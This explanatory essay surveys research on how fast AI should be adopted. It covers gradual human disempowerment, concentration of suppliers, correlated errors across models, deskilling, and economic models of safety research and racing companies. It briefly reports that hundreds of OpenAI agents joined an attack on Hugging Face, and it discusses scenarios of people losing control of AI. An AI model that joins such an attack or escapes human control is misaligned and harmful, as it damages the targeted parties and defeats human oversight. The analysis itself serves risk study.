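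Suppose a forest gains one unit of fuel a year and a fire's damage grows with the square of the fuel it burns. Six fires at ten-year intervals do 600 units of damage in total, while one fire after sixty years does 3,600. Real forests vary more, and some mountain forests naturally burn rarely but intensely. Hotter, drier weather has also made fires worse.

Introducing AI slowly could have a similar effect if it kept people from encountering small failures while the potential for a large one grew, as in an overhang. But forest managers went wrong by suppressing small shocks, which is different from making a change slowly. Land managers now often light small fires on purpose, in mild weather and within a limited area. Staged release can work similarly if developers let the limited group of users run into real problems and report them openly.

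Releasing AI in small steps would not prevent the danger that Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over society without a sudden advance in AI or an AI system turning openly hostile. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each replacement may make sense to whoever makes it, even though nobody has chosen the overall result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

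Suppose the clerks in a tax office make all its decisions, and each year the office hands 5 per cent of their remaining decisions to software. After twenty years the clerks would make only 36 per cent of the decisions, but a rule requiring an inquiry whenever their share falls by more than 10 per cent in a year would never have applied. If the office had made the same change in a single year, the rule would have required an inquiry.

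The office could avoid this by tracking the total change as well as the yearly change. If it also ordered an inquiry when the clerks' share fell below 70 per cent, the inquiry would begin in the seventh year, while clerks still made most of the decisions. A faster change would have attracted attention but left less time to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on slowness alone, but they give no reason to hurry. They want people to moderate the growth of AI's influence and strengthen their own.

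*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people lose power assume that AI progress continues without interruption in the meantime. People whose incomes fell might interrupt it by voting for limits on AI long before they lost control. They could do so only if they noticed the trend while their votes still decided what governments did.

Because each step favours what works best at that moment, the worms in rising salt lose genetic types they would need later, and the clerks in the tax office similarly lose skills. Suppose the office needs 60 practised clerks to keep working if its software fails, but has only 40. If it trains five more each year, a four-year delay fills the gap, and a fifth year adds little. If it trains nobody and five clerks leave each year, the same delay leaves it with 20, so it would have been better prepared for a failure if the software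 had arrived at once.

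## How concentrated and how alike AI systems are

If a tax office's software fails, the office can fall back on its clerks or switch to another company's software. Switching helps only if another supplier's product has not failed for the same reason. A few companies supply most of the AI models that businesses use, and researchers disagree about how similar those models are.

### A few suppliers and a changing lead

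The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that three companies supplied 88 per cent of businesses' direct access to large language models in late 2025, with Anthropic at 40 per cent, OpenAI at 27 and Google at 21. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that Anthropic leads. This interest matters more for the ranking than for the degree of concentration. The concentration index H is about 0.28 on Menlo's figures, and it would be 0.27 if ten percentage points of Anthropic's share really belonged to OpenAI. The estimate covers only businesses that connect their own software to a model, so it leaves out people who use chatbots directly.

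Ownership of computing power is also concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they listed rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. About 75 per cent of the listed computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are rough, because the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Suppliers also depend on one another. Google sells its own Gemini models and rents computing power to Anthropic, which makes Claude, so a customer who pays for both models as a precaution could lose both if Google's data centres failed.

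The lead in AI changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. This is good evidence that nobody had gained lasting dominance by then. But the lead can keep changing for years within a small group of companies.

### How often models make the same mistake

Three suppliers give a customer redundancy, but they provide response diversity only if their models get different questions wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With four possible answers, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers tempt almost anyone,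 so this doesn't prove that shared training data or methods cause the agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether stronger models err more alike. Two very accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair comparison must allow for accuracy. If two independent models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are right or both wrong is

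p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 68 per cent of questions. Goel and colleagues used a more detailed measure of agreement beyond this kind of baseline and found that it rises with capability. This matters because developers increasingly use one AI system to check another.

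*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed how much such findings depend on the baseline. For example, two models might take a test in which half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right. The other half are so hard that each model gets only 60 per cent right, independently of the other. Each model scores 80 per cent overall, and they agree on 76 per cent of the questions. The simple baseline would predict 68 per cent agreement from those scores and count the extra eight percentage points as likeness, although the models share nothing except the difficulty of the test.

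When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the questions in the data that Kim's team had used, much of the apparent likeness between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But a second experiment made this result hard to interpret. OpenAI's models probably share much of their design and training, but they looked unrelated when Jo's team analysed them alone. Their likeness showed up only when the sample also included other companies' models. If every model in a sample misses the same questions, the method counts those questions as hard, so monoculture becomes harder to measure as it becomes more complete.

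Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the likeness among a set of 451 mostly open models is real. The models fell into two groups, which matched who had built them better than which subjects they were good at. For a smaller set of 72 models, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect the likeness.

A customer who wants a backup needs to know how often both models fail at once. In the example, both are wrong on 8 per cent of the questions, twice the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent, so the second model is a worse backup than it looks. The remedy depends on the cause. A third developer with different data could help if the first two trained on the same flawed data, but if the questions are hard for all language models, the customer needs a person or another kind of software.

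Developers may also be able to train models that fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that don't all fail on the same case. It can if the mistakes come from random choices during training, because developers can train again with new random choices. Retraining doesn't help if the data lack the relevant cases. Suppose one loan applicant in 100 belongs to an unusual but creditworthy group. A sample of 100 past applicants has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from the group, and every model trained on that sample might then reject all its members. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 460 applicants.

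### Matching when it would be better to differ

Similar answers can cause trouble even when none of them is wrong. If a main road closes and every driver's phone suggests the same detour, the detour jams. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this kind of situation with 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. Each had to do twelve simple tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and others had to differ from it. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

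| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at giving matching answers but much worse at giving different ones. When they were trying to differ, their written reasoning often included the right strategy of choosing something obscure, but two copies of a model still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. This rate varied widely between models and was 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 93 per cent for Gemma 3. Models that reason step by step did better on average.

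Pairing different models removed two-thirds of the unwanted matches, which supports using several suppliers. But naming a city is a very simple task, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Agents in real use would also have different data and instructions, which could make their choices vary more.

People who use the same AI don't necessarily end up with the same ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from data. Many of these programs need a starting number for their random choices, and programmers usually treat the exact number as unimportant. They have long liked 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among the programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92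 per cent by May 2026.

The wording of the code also became more alike, especially variable names and the routines for loading and plotting data. But Burtch found no significant change over time in how similar the programs' methods were, probably because contestants choose the method themselves and leave the details to the AI. Methods could therefore become less varied if people began to leave that choice to the AI too. There is already a slight sign of this, as methods were a little more similar on one of Burtch's two measures in contests where more of the code seemed to be AI-written. Unlike many jobs, Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals have missed.

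Shared details can still cause correlated failures, for instance if thousands of programs use the same flawed software library.

### When a better shared tool makes things worse

Even a tool that is better than every alternative can do harm once everyone uses it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for companies that use algorithms to choose job applicants.

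In a simple version of their argument, two companies each hire one person, and one applicant is much better than the rest. The companies choose in random order. Each has its own screening program, which identifies the best applicant half the time, independently of the other's. Both companies can instead buy the same commercial program, which identifies her 70 per cent of the time. Hiring her is worth 100 to a company, and hiring anyone else is worth nothing extra.

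| Programs in use | Average gain to each company | Chance that somebody hires the star |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own | 37.5 | 75% |
| Both use the shared one | 35 | 70% |
| One uses its own, one the shared one | 32.5 and 52.5 | 85% |

A company gains by buying the shared program whatever its rival does. It gets 52.5 instead of 37.5 if the rival keeps its own program, and 35 instead of 32.5 if the rival buys the shared one. So both buy it, and each gets 35, less than the 37.5 each would get if neither had bought it. If the shared program overlooks the star, neither company hires her, whereas two separate programs would give her two independent chances.

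Hedden and Raghavan (the latter of whom helped to prove the 2021 result) nevertheless think critics have exaggerated the danger in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They cite later work showing that when companies are free to choose their tools, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one they end up with. In the example it is only about 1.2 times as good, because somebody hires the star 85 per cent of the time under the best arrangement and 70 per cent under the one the companies choose.

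The most common objection to shared algorithms is that an applicant rejected by one company will be rejected by all the others. Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. Once the first company has hired its favourite, the next hires the runner-up, so as many people are employed as before. Sharing could shut out a whole social group if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group. If none were, sharing one would guarantee that no group was shut out entirely, while a mixture of algorithms could still exclude a group by chance.

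They also reject objections about people's power to improve their own chances. A single algorithm may encourage applicants to learn tricks that raise their scores without making them better workers, but when companies use many algorithms, an applicant can still pick one company and learn the tricks that work there.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms together usually capture more information than one algorithm of the same quality. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 applicants, companies with separate estimates chose better people than companies that shared one estimate. Companies that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. A shared system can therefore be very accurate if somebody pays to collect the information, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt this will happen often.

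The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that a shared system may stop exploring. For example, a hiring site may stop showing a good applicant's profile if the first few employers to see it happen to pass over it, and then nobody learns that she was good. Sites with separate records might give her another chance.

The reply about jobs works because the number of jobs is fixed, so one person's loss is another's gain. Many of the failures that matter for resilience have no such offsetting gain. When a shared supplier's outage closes every pharmacy in a city, patients go without medicine and nobody else gets it instead. Averaging many estimates doesn't solve this either, because the average still comes from one system.

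### Language models in a simulated market

When traders in a financial market share a judgement about an asset's value, they move its price closer to that value if they are right and further away if they are wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies both effects.

They first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. The situations differed in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, in recent price movements and volatility, and in analysts' opinions. For each model, they set aside the part of its trading that responded to the gap, because that part moves the price toward the true value. They then measured the correlation between the remaining parts for each of the 21 pairs of models.

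The correlation was higher between more capable models. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 48 or 58 per cent of the variation, depending on which of two general tests measured capability. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. When Ross and colleagues averaged the models' remaining trades, the variance could not fall below 0.010 (the rs² term in the variance formula), about half the 0.021 of a single model.

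These results are less certain than they look because the 21 pairs are not independent: each model appears in six of them. More capable models may also agree more just because they are less erratic, and that could make the market safer. If r is 0.3 and s² is 0.04, the floor is 0.012. If r doubles to 0.6 but s² drops to 0.015, the floor falls to 0.009. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both r and s², but they report a single floor for the whole panel, which cannot show whether the floor rises with capability.

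Ross and colleagues then built a market with one asset and 100 rounds of trading. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling. The researchers varied the share of language models among the traders from zero to 100 per cent. In each run, these were all copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Each model received the price, its own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random.

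The price stayed closer to the true value as that share rose. When all the traders were language models, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong.

In a further experiment, every language model also read eight comments about the market in each round. When the comments were mixed and vague, the models still kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did. In other runs, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told traders to use a lower figure. The average error rose with the share of language models, reaching five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price in the right direction under the mixed comments, but when all eight comments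 made the same claim, only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did.

The random traders could not read the comments, so the comments could not mislead them. The experiment included no human traders, who would also have pushed the price the wrong way if they had believed the same false news. It therefore shows that language models can be misled together, but not that they are worse than the people they might replace. Each run also used copies of only one model, so the simulation can't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. Ross and colleagues add that real markets have many assets and traders who adapt to one another.

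Similar problems can arise within one organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They list "monoculture collapse" as one danger, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same input. Copies of one developer's agents can also act together. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face the month before.

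### What financial regulators have found

Financial regulators worry about shared AI suppliers but have little data on them. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on the same few models, they might misjudge risks in the same way or all sell at once. In October the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of the largest economies, reported that finance companies depend on a small number of suppliers for AI chips, cloud computing and models. It also found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this dependence.

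In November 2025 the European Union's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers to the financial sector, which brought them under direct oversight. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also host AI models. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's regulators for waiting to see what AI would do, and called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

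Such tests could fill part of the gap in the evidence. A regulator could give many banks' systems the same false report and count how many try to sell. That would measure joint failure directly, without having to settle which baseline is right.

### When people lose the skill to take over

If AI systems fail together, the remaining backup is people who can do the work themselves. But people get worse at work they no longer do. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After 12 weeks of AI assistance, their detection rate for precancerous growths without it was 21 per cent lower than before. Students who could use GPT-4 freely for practice scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it than students who had never had it. Those whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline.

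Loss of skill can make AI adoption hard to reverse. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models fund managers who adopt AI partly because they fear for their careers if they don't. When this pressure passes a threshold, most of them adopt it at about the same time. Their own judgement then deteriorates, so they keep using AI even when the pressure falls back to that threshold. For example, they might adopt AI when the pressure reaches 60 but give it up only when it falls below 40. At a pressure of 50, most managers could be using AI or not, depending on whether the pressure was last above 60 or below 40.

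Meng and Chen estimate that AI adoption makes losses in extreme market episodes 18 to 54 per cent larger. They base this on the holdings of 10,957 US investment managers between 2013 and 2024. However, they infer how many managers use AI from how similar the managers' holdings have become, which assumes part of what they want to show. Their data are also quarterly and include few crises.

Park and colleagues offer a more general model. H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they hand over to AI. Skill changes at the rate

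dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

In the model, people learn from the work they still do, at a rate set by α, and forget because of the work they hand over to the AI, at a rate set by β. Under a second equation, they hand over more work for as long as the AI is more capable than they are, and do so faster if others do the same. In simulations, average skill stayed above 80 per cent while the AI was less than 80 per cent as capable as an expert, but was 59 per cent when the AI was 85 per cent as capable and 16 per cent when it was 90 per cent as capable.

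Park and colleagues say that this loss is almost permanent even if people stop using the AI, but their equation implies that people would recover, though too slowly for an emergency. If people do all the work themselves again (D = 0), going from no skill to 80 per cent takes a little over four times as long as going from 50 to 80 per cent. The second equation shows a bigger obstacle to recovery. While the AI is still available and better than they are, people go on handing over work and never get the practice they would need to recover.

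A rule that people must do a fifth of the work themselves left 92 per cent more skill in the simulations than there was without the rule. How well it would work in practice depends on how fast people learn and forget. If D stays at 0.8, skill settles at about

1 − 4β/α.

In the model, people whose α is twenty times their β keep 80 per cent of their skill, those with a ratio of ten keep 60 per cent, and those with a ratio below four keep almost none. When Park and colleagues fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, the ratio was about three, so a fifth of the work would be far too little to preserve their skill. But that fit used internet access as a stand-in for handing over work, and scores can fall for many other reasons. The team's estimates for doctors, pilots and other groups each rest on a single measurement.

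A tax office could find out how much practice its clerks need by switching off the software for one day a month and counting how many returns they assess correctly. If the number fell from month to month, the clerks would need more practice than they were getting.

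## What economic models say about the best speed of adoption

Economists who model the best speed of adoption weigh what a society would learn by going slower against the use of the technology it would lose. Similarly, a tax office that switches off its software for a day learns something about its clerks but loses a day's use of the software. The economists' advice ranges from adopting a technology everywhere at once to stretching eighteen months of AI progress over almost six years. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people discover a danger and whether they can undo it.

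### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Whether or not anyone uses the technology, people become more confident that no disaster is coming the longer they go without one.

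An example with invented numbers shows why a cautious start can be better. A country has ten sectors, of which five are low-risk, such as bookkeeping, and five are high-risk, such as electricity. Each sector that adopts AI in the first period gains 1 in that period. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI is harmful. If it is harmless, each sector using it in the second period gains 5. If it is harmful, each low-risk sector using it in the second period loses 2, and each high-risk sector using it loses 20. Everyone knows by the second period whether AI is harmful, but a sector that has already adopted it cannot stop using it.

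Adopting AI everywhere at once is worth 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 110, or 28 on average. Starting with the low-risk sectors and deciding about the others later is worth 5 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10, or 43. Adopting nothing until the second period is worth 40. The country does best by starting where a mistake does little harm, much as the reformers in Dewatripont and Roland's model start with a step they can learn from.

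Left to themselves, firms would adopt AI faster than is best for society. Suppose early adoption in a high-risk sector gains a firm 1 and causes damage that averages 4. If the firm pays for only a tenth of the damage, its average cost is 0.4, so it adopts. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy.

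In the full model, each sector has its own best moment to adopt. Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. Let μ be the chance that the new technology is harmful, λ the yearly rate at which a harmful one causes a disaster, and η the chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, and people discount the future at rate ρ. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

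Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain. The right side is the yearly risk of getting stuck with a harmful technology, multiplied by the cost of being stuck. That cost is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. The chance μ falls as years pass without a disaster:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

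The table applies this rule to invented numbers. The new technology has an even chance of being harmful and starts out 25 per cent more productive than the old one, whose output grows by 1 per cent a year. Damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to six times the new technology's output. The remaining values are 20 per cent a year for λ, one half for η and 5 per cent for ρ.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Sectors using it if it grows 3% a year | Sectors using it if it grows 4% a year |
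|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | None | None |
| 10 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| 15 | 5% | 28% | 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% | 60% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up because the damage a sector can tolerate rises roughly with 1/μ, where μ is the probability of the danger. As μ falls, 1/μ grows little while the danger is still likely and very quickly once it is unlikely.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that, after a short initial period, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster growth increases the damage a harmful technology can do. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so getting stuck with a harmful technology is much worse than a few years' delay. This result assumes that a harmful technology does more damage than good, so that every sector would stop using it if it could.

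If a government can tax each sector separately, it can get firms to follow the best path of adoption. If it can't, Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people can discover a harm only by using AI, and that they are more likely to discover it the more they use it. He calls the alternative "lab learning", in which people learn of the danger as time passes, however much they use AI.

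Suppose now that the ten-sector country's chance of spotting a harmful AI in the first period equals the share of sectors using it. If half the sectors use AI, the country misses half of all harmful systems and then adopts them everywhere. If no sector uses AI, the country learns nothing in the first period.

| How people learn, and whether sectors can switch back | Adopt everywhere now | Start with low-risk sectors | Wait |
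|---|---|---|---|
| From time; no way back | 28 | 43 | 40 |
| From time; sectors can switch back | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| From use only; no way back | 28 | 33 | 18 |
| From use only; sectors can switch back | 50 | 34 | 18 |

When people learn only by using AI, waiting becomes by far the worst choice, but this alone does not make full adoption the best one. In this example, full adoption is best when sectors can switch back, regardless of how people learn.

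When people expect AI to do more harm than good, whether they should adopt it now or wait can depend on how they learn about the harm. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a period, has a 40 per cent chance of causing harm of 30 a period, and can be withdrawn. Using it for one period brings an average net loss of 2. If that reveals whether AI is harmful, the country can keep it only if it is harmless, which gives a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the next period, so the trial is worth 4 overall. If laboratory tests could reveal the same thing without anyone using AI, waiting would be worth 6. Gans therefore reverses the advice to wait when a harm shows up only in use and people can undo it.

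The right assumption depends on the harm. Testers can find out before release whether a model helps people make a virus, but nobody knew how much skill doctors would lose until they had worked with AI for several weeks. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. This case is closest to the third row of the table, where a limited start is best. Gans's argument for speed doesn't apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

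In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give similar advice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their approach, a regulator first decides whether to release an AI system at once or test it with a limited group, and after a test either releases or withdraws the system. They find that a tax on harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

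An experiment can also be too small to help. Suppose that, in the third row of the table, use in half the sectors revealed only 10% of harmful systems instead of 50%. Starting with the low-risk sectors would then be worth 25, less than the 28 from adopting AI everywhere at once.

### Growth against survival

Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) models AI as raising economic growth but having a small chance of causing human extinction. People know the risk from the start, so they learn nothing by waiting. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, whether people should use AI depends crucially on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and on whether that value has an upper limit.

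An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a year of life at today's level of consumption is worth 6 and being dead is worth 0, and let *c* be future consumption as a multiple of today's. If a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If it is worth 7 − 1/*c*, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the total never reaches 7. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is the one at which the expected value of a year is still 6.

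| Consumption rises | Highest acceptable risk if every doubling adds the same | Highest acceptable risk if each doubling adds half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000-fold | 54% | 14% |

In the second formula, where the value of consumption has an upper limit, no amount of wealth justifies a risk above one in seven. The acceptable risk also falls as people get richer. They would accept a 7.7 per cent risk to double today's consumption, but only a 0.7 per cent risk to go from ten times today's level to twenty. They might therefore use a dangerous technology for a while and then stop.

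Longer life changes the answer more than greater wealth does. If AI also doubled the length of life, the 13 per cent in the table would rise to 57 per cent. Longer life is also why so much risk is acceptable in Bostrom's calculation.

Both calculations compare AI with a safe alternative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study what happens when staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous, and find that faster progress can then lower the total risk. Suppose humanity must pass through ten stages of technology to reach a safe one. Each year carries a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction, and each step adds 0.5 per cent. The total risk is 22 per cent at ten years a stage and 14 per cent at five, because people take the same ten steps but face the annual risk for half as long.

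This result depends on quick steps being no more dangerous than slow ones. If doubling the speed also doubled the risk of each step, the best pace would be five years per stage, with a total risk of 18 per cent. Going twice as fast or half as fast would raise that total to 22 per cent. The advice also assumes that a safe stage exists. In an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, risk rises as people grow richer, then falls once society has moved enough researchers into protection. If that shift never happens, faster growth doesn't shorten the dangerous period.

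### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models adoption when people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it cannot scale back down. The company cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success, and it may know more than the regulator.

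One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might allow a system one million users this year and two million next year if no harm appears. The cap holds a company that wants to go faster to the scale the regulator would choose based on what it knows. A company whose private tests look bad may choose to stay below the cap. Because the company favors growth more than society does, society also benefits when the company chooses to hold back.

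Under the adaptive limit, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself, whatever the company knows. It is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Under the others, a company might adjust its behaviour to get the rules changed.

Unlike the results of the earlier models, this guarantee does not depend on how the company learns. But the regulator must be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap. A cap also cannot speed up a company that is too cautious. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of legal liability.

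The model doesn't determine how high the limit should be. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that more powerful AI had not caused significant harm, and that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month. If the limit had been adaptive, a regulator could have tightened it in response.

### Safety research against the clock

Delay can also give researchers time to make the technology safer. The economist Li Gan (not Joshua Gans) studies this in three papers from November 2026, all using a model in which an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that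 people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The monthly danger is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] e^(−S),

where F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term with h is the danger of having a model of that strength in use for a month. The term with k is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both.

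In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both that the danger from each of three companies will stay below about 1.6 per cent a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. A longer delay might let a rival country overtake. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve its danger nearly six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months. The 18 months at full speed and the year of delay give the regulator 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule will allow both promises to be kept.

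One plan comes close to this limit. The company spends the first year on safety research alone. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after that year an eighth of it can do the capability research that would have needed half at the start. The company then follows the original path a year late and puts the rest of its computing power into safety. It can keep both promises this way if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. But customers receive no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of its value over five years.

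The plan relies on early safety knowledge still working on much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the plan would fail even at the assumed productivity. If, in addition to that loss, stronger models tripled the productivity of safety research, the best time for a year's pause would be after about nine months instead of at the start, which is closer to Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause late.

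If safety research achieved nothing, giving less computing power to capability research would raise the risk, because people would live longer with each dangerous model. Limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would add about 5 percentage points. A year's pause at the start would still lower the risk by almost 5 points, because computing power would build up while the models were fairly harmless, and the company would then pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly. The benefit of this overhang depends on the assumption that a given step in capability is no more dangerous when it happens faster.

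A regulator could keep monthly danger within its promised ceiling and still allow a high total risk. If three companies stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. The risk in Gan's plan is low because monthly danger stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines whether computing power for safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Development slows only if it comes from capability research. The model limits customers' losses to 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received in the 18 months. Taking the computing power from customers and concentrating safety work early lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk at full speed is assumed to be lower. Slowing capability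 research as well would reduce the risk by less than one further percentage point in either case.

Slowing development is expensive in this model because it delays the point at which the company can give customers the computing power it uses for capability research. Gan finds that taking computing power from customers is cheaper than slowing research if customers would later get more than 63.5 per cent of the freed power. Slowing research would be cheaper if the freed chips were badly suited to serving customers, if customers could manage with much less computing power, or if the company already put more than 64 per cent of its computing power into research. Gan notes that at least 73 per cent of one leading company's spending on computing, according to its 2026 accounts, went to uses other than serving paying customers. The case for leaving development at full speed may therefore not apply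 to that company.

### Why competing companies go faster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts several companies into the same model. They share the danger of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. A company that accepts one more month of delay loses a little interest and some of its chance of winning. It therefore slows down only if that month reduces the total danger by at least

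Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly interest rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake for the companies, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. With three companies, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the sum is about 8.3 per cent. If a common rule slows all companies together, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, because no company loses ground to a rival and the rule is based on the whole danger instead of one company's third of it.

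| Companies | Months to the final model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

If one of the three companies alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow only slightly and the risk would be 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under a rule that binds everyone. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, with no limit on speed, the companies would race harder and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. Gan applies this result to the safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for audits but does not limit speed.

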